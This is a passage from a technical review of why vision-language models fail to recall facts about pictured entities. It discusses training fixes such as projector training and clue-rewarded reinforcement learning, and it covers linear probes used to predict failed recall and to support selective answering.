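Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B had little or no recall gap in the 14-model benchmark, even without written reasoning. Unlike the LLaVA models, they also depended on early sublayers at the image tokens. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that extensive multimodal training enabled these models to form entity representations early enough to use the text mechanism.

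This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of training, because the models also differ in training data, vision encoder, language model, architecture and which parts the developers trained. Qwen2.5-VL's scores may also partly reflect facts it learned during multimodal training.

Qwen2.5-VL has a small recall gap despite being adapter-based, so a small gap doesn't require training on images from the start. A newer language model isn't enough for a small gap either, because LLaVA-MORE uses Llama 3.1 and still has one of the largest gaps. Cohen and colleagues found a similar relative loss in versions of LLaVA-MORE with CLIP and SigLIP encoders. Researchers still need to train copies of one model on increasing amounts of visual data, then measure the recall gap and the role of early MLP sublayers at each stage.

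A more controlled study, *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026), suggests that models can recall some knowledge from images without extensive training of the backbone. It kept the vision encoder and language model frozen and trained only the mapping between them. It then tested whether the VLM could name the broader category of a pictured object, such as "bird" for a robin, as more and more examples of those categories were removed from the visual training. The models still generalised when training contained no examples of a category name, so the language model must have supplied the link between the object and its category.

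When the researchers mismatched images and labels, generalisation still occurred only if the images within each category looked alike. Visual similarity therefore seems to matter, along with knowledge from text. That could limit how far the result extends to individual people, because musicians born in the same city don't look alike. InstructBLIP also keeps its encoder and language model frozen, but it still showed a large recall gap in tests by Ashok and colleagues.

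### Training for alignment, recall or recognition

If the problem is the form of the image tokens, training could target it. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds an objective that trains image tokens to decode to words describing their part of the picture, so that a patch showing part of a cat gives "cat" a high score. This strengthens the alignment between image tokens and the vocabulary deep in the network, but name recall begins in the early layers. An image token that decodes to "cat" in a late layer may still fail to activate the early MLP sublayers. The word "cat" also doesn't identify a particular individual.

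Ashok and colleagues propose training the projector on factual recall. Developers usually train it by having the model caption pictures, which rewards describing visible content, such as "large stones in a field". Ashok and colleagues would add questions about facts the picture doesn't show, such as where Stonehenge is, so that the projector learns to produce vectors the language model can recall those facts from. They haven't tested this. Training only the projector and evaluating on entities absent from training would make it a good test of the mismatch explanation, because the projector couldn't simply memorise the answers.

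Min and colleagues tried to improve identification instead, using reinforcement learning on Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. During training, the model gave eight responses to each request to name a pictured entity. The standard method rewards every token in a response according to Â, which measures how the response's correctness compares with the average of the eight. The new method, ClueRL, adds a second term for tokens that state a distinctive clue:

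A_t = Â + λ(L̄/|S|)Âᶜ for clue tokens, and A_t = Â for all others

Here Âᶜ compares the responses by whether they state a clue, |S| is the number of clue tokens, L̄ is the average response length, and λ sets the strength of the extra term. A response can therefore earn credit for mentioning Saint Peter's keys even if it gives the wrong name.

The training used only naming questions and excluded entities that appear in the test sets, but average accuracy on factual questions still rose from 43.7% to 45.7% in the smaller model and from 50.3% to 51.9% in the larger one. Standard reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 1.4 and 0.7 points, so the clue reward added less than a point in each model.

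Better naming seems to explain much of this gain. The number of pictures that Qwen3.5-9B identified correctly in all eight attempts rose from 693 to 794 out of 2,264. But on ViQuAE, the untrained model answered 55.9% of the factual questions correctly and named only 41.6% of the entities, so it must have answered some questions without being able to name the entity reliably, perhaps from visible clues. This makes it harder to judge how much of the gain comes from recalling stored facts.

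### Detecting failed recall

A system that can't restore recall of a fact can still avoid giving a wrong answer. Ashok and colleagues trained linear probes on layer 20 of LLaVA-Vicuna-7B to predict whether the model would fail to recall a fact from a picture. The table compares the probes with always guessing the more common outcome and with using perplexity, which measures the model's uncertainty about the words of its answer.

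| Dataset | Probe | Perplexity | Always guessing the common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.3% | 55.0% | 81.5% |
| CIFAR100 (everyday objects) | 98.1% | 65.0% | 64.0% |
| Food101 | 94.6% | 67.7% | 66.5% |
| Landmarks | 92.6% | 68.3% | 52.8% |
| OK-VQA | 64.3% | 60.2% | 51.3% |

The accuracies above 92% come from the four controlled datasets, which include only questions where the model could recognise the entity and already knew the answer. OK-VQA has no such filter, so its errors also include failed recognition and missing knowledge, and the probe is much less accurate there. Even on the controlled datasets, a probe might learn that certain questions or entities are usually difficult. Training a probe on the question's wording alone would show how much this contributes to the accuracy.

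Ashok and colleagues then used the probes for selective answering, in which a system answers only when it expects to be right. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

risk = wrong answers / questions answered

A system can reduce its risk by refusing almost everything, so a useful method has to raise coverage without raising risk. The researchers trained each probe on three datasets and applied it to a fourth without retraining.

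| Dataset | Coverage and risk, perplexity | Coverage and risk, probe | Coverage and risk, both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 43.5%, 22.9% | 52.4%, 23.2% | 52.1%, 22.3% |
| Food101 | 56.8%, 15.9% | 59.2%, 16.8% | 60.4%, 15.9% |
| Landmarks | 51.9%, 29.4% | 54.3%, 31.1% | 53.8%, 29.3% |
| OK-VQA | 58.0%, 42.1% | 66.6%, 39.2% | 59.0%, 41.5% |

The abstract reports that the probes raise coverage by an absolute 7.87%, but this figure is the average relative increase from combining the probe with perplexity. The average absolute increase in the table is about 3.8 percentage points. The reported 0.9% reduction in risk is also relative and amounts to about 0.3 points. The probe alone raised coverage by 5.6 points on average, with almost no change in average risk. On OK-VQA, the probe alone improved both measures, though 39% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

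A system could also use a probe to decide when to have the model write the entity's name before answering. This would use extra tokens only when the probe predicted that direct recall would fail. Ashok and colleagues didn't test this combination.

Changing the activations at a layer where a problem is detected won't necessarily fix it. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) describes three VLMs whose middle layers contained correct answers that the models didn't give. Patching those layers did not produce the answers, and only one attention head in InternVL3 had a clear causal effect. The paper leaves open whether finer-grained patching might succeed. Its tests concerned which objects were in a picture, so they don't show whether the same is true of failed factual recall.
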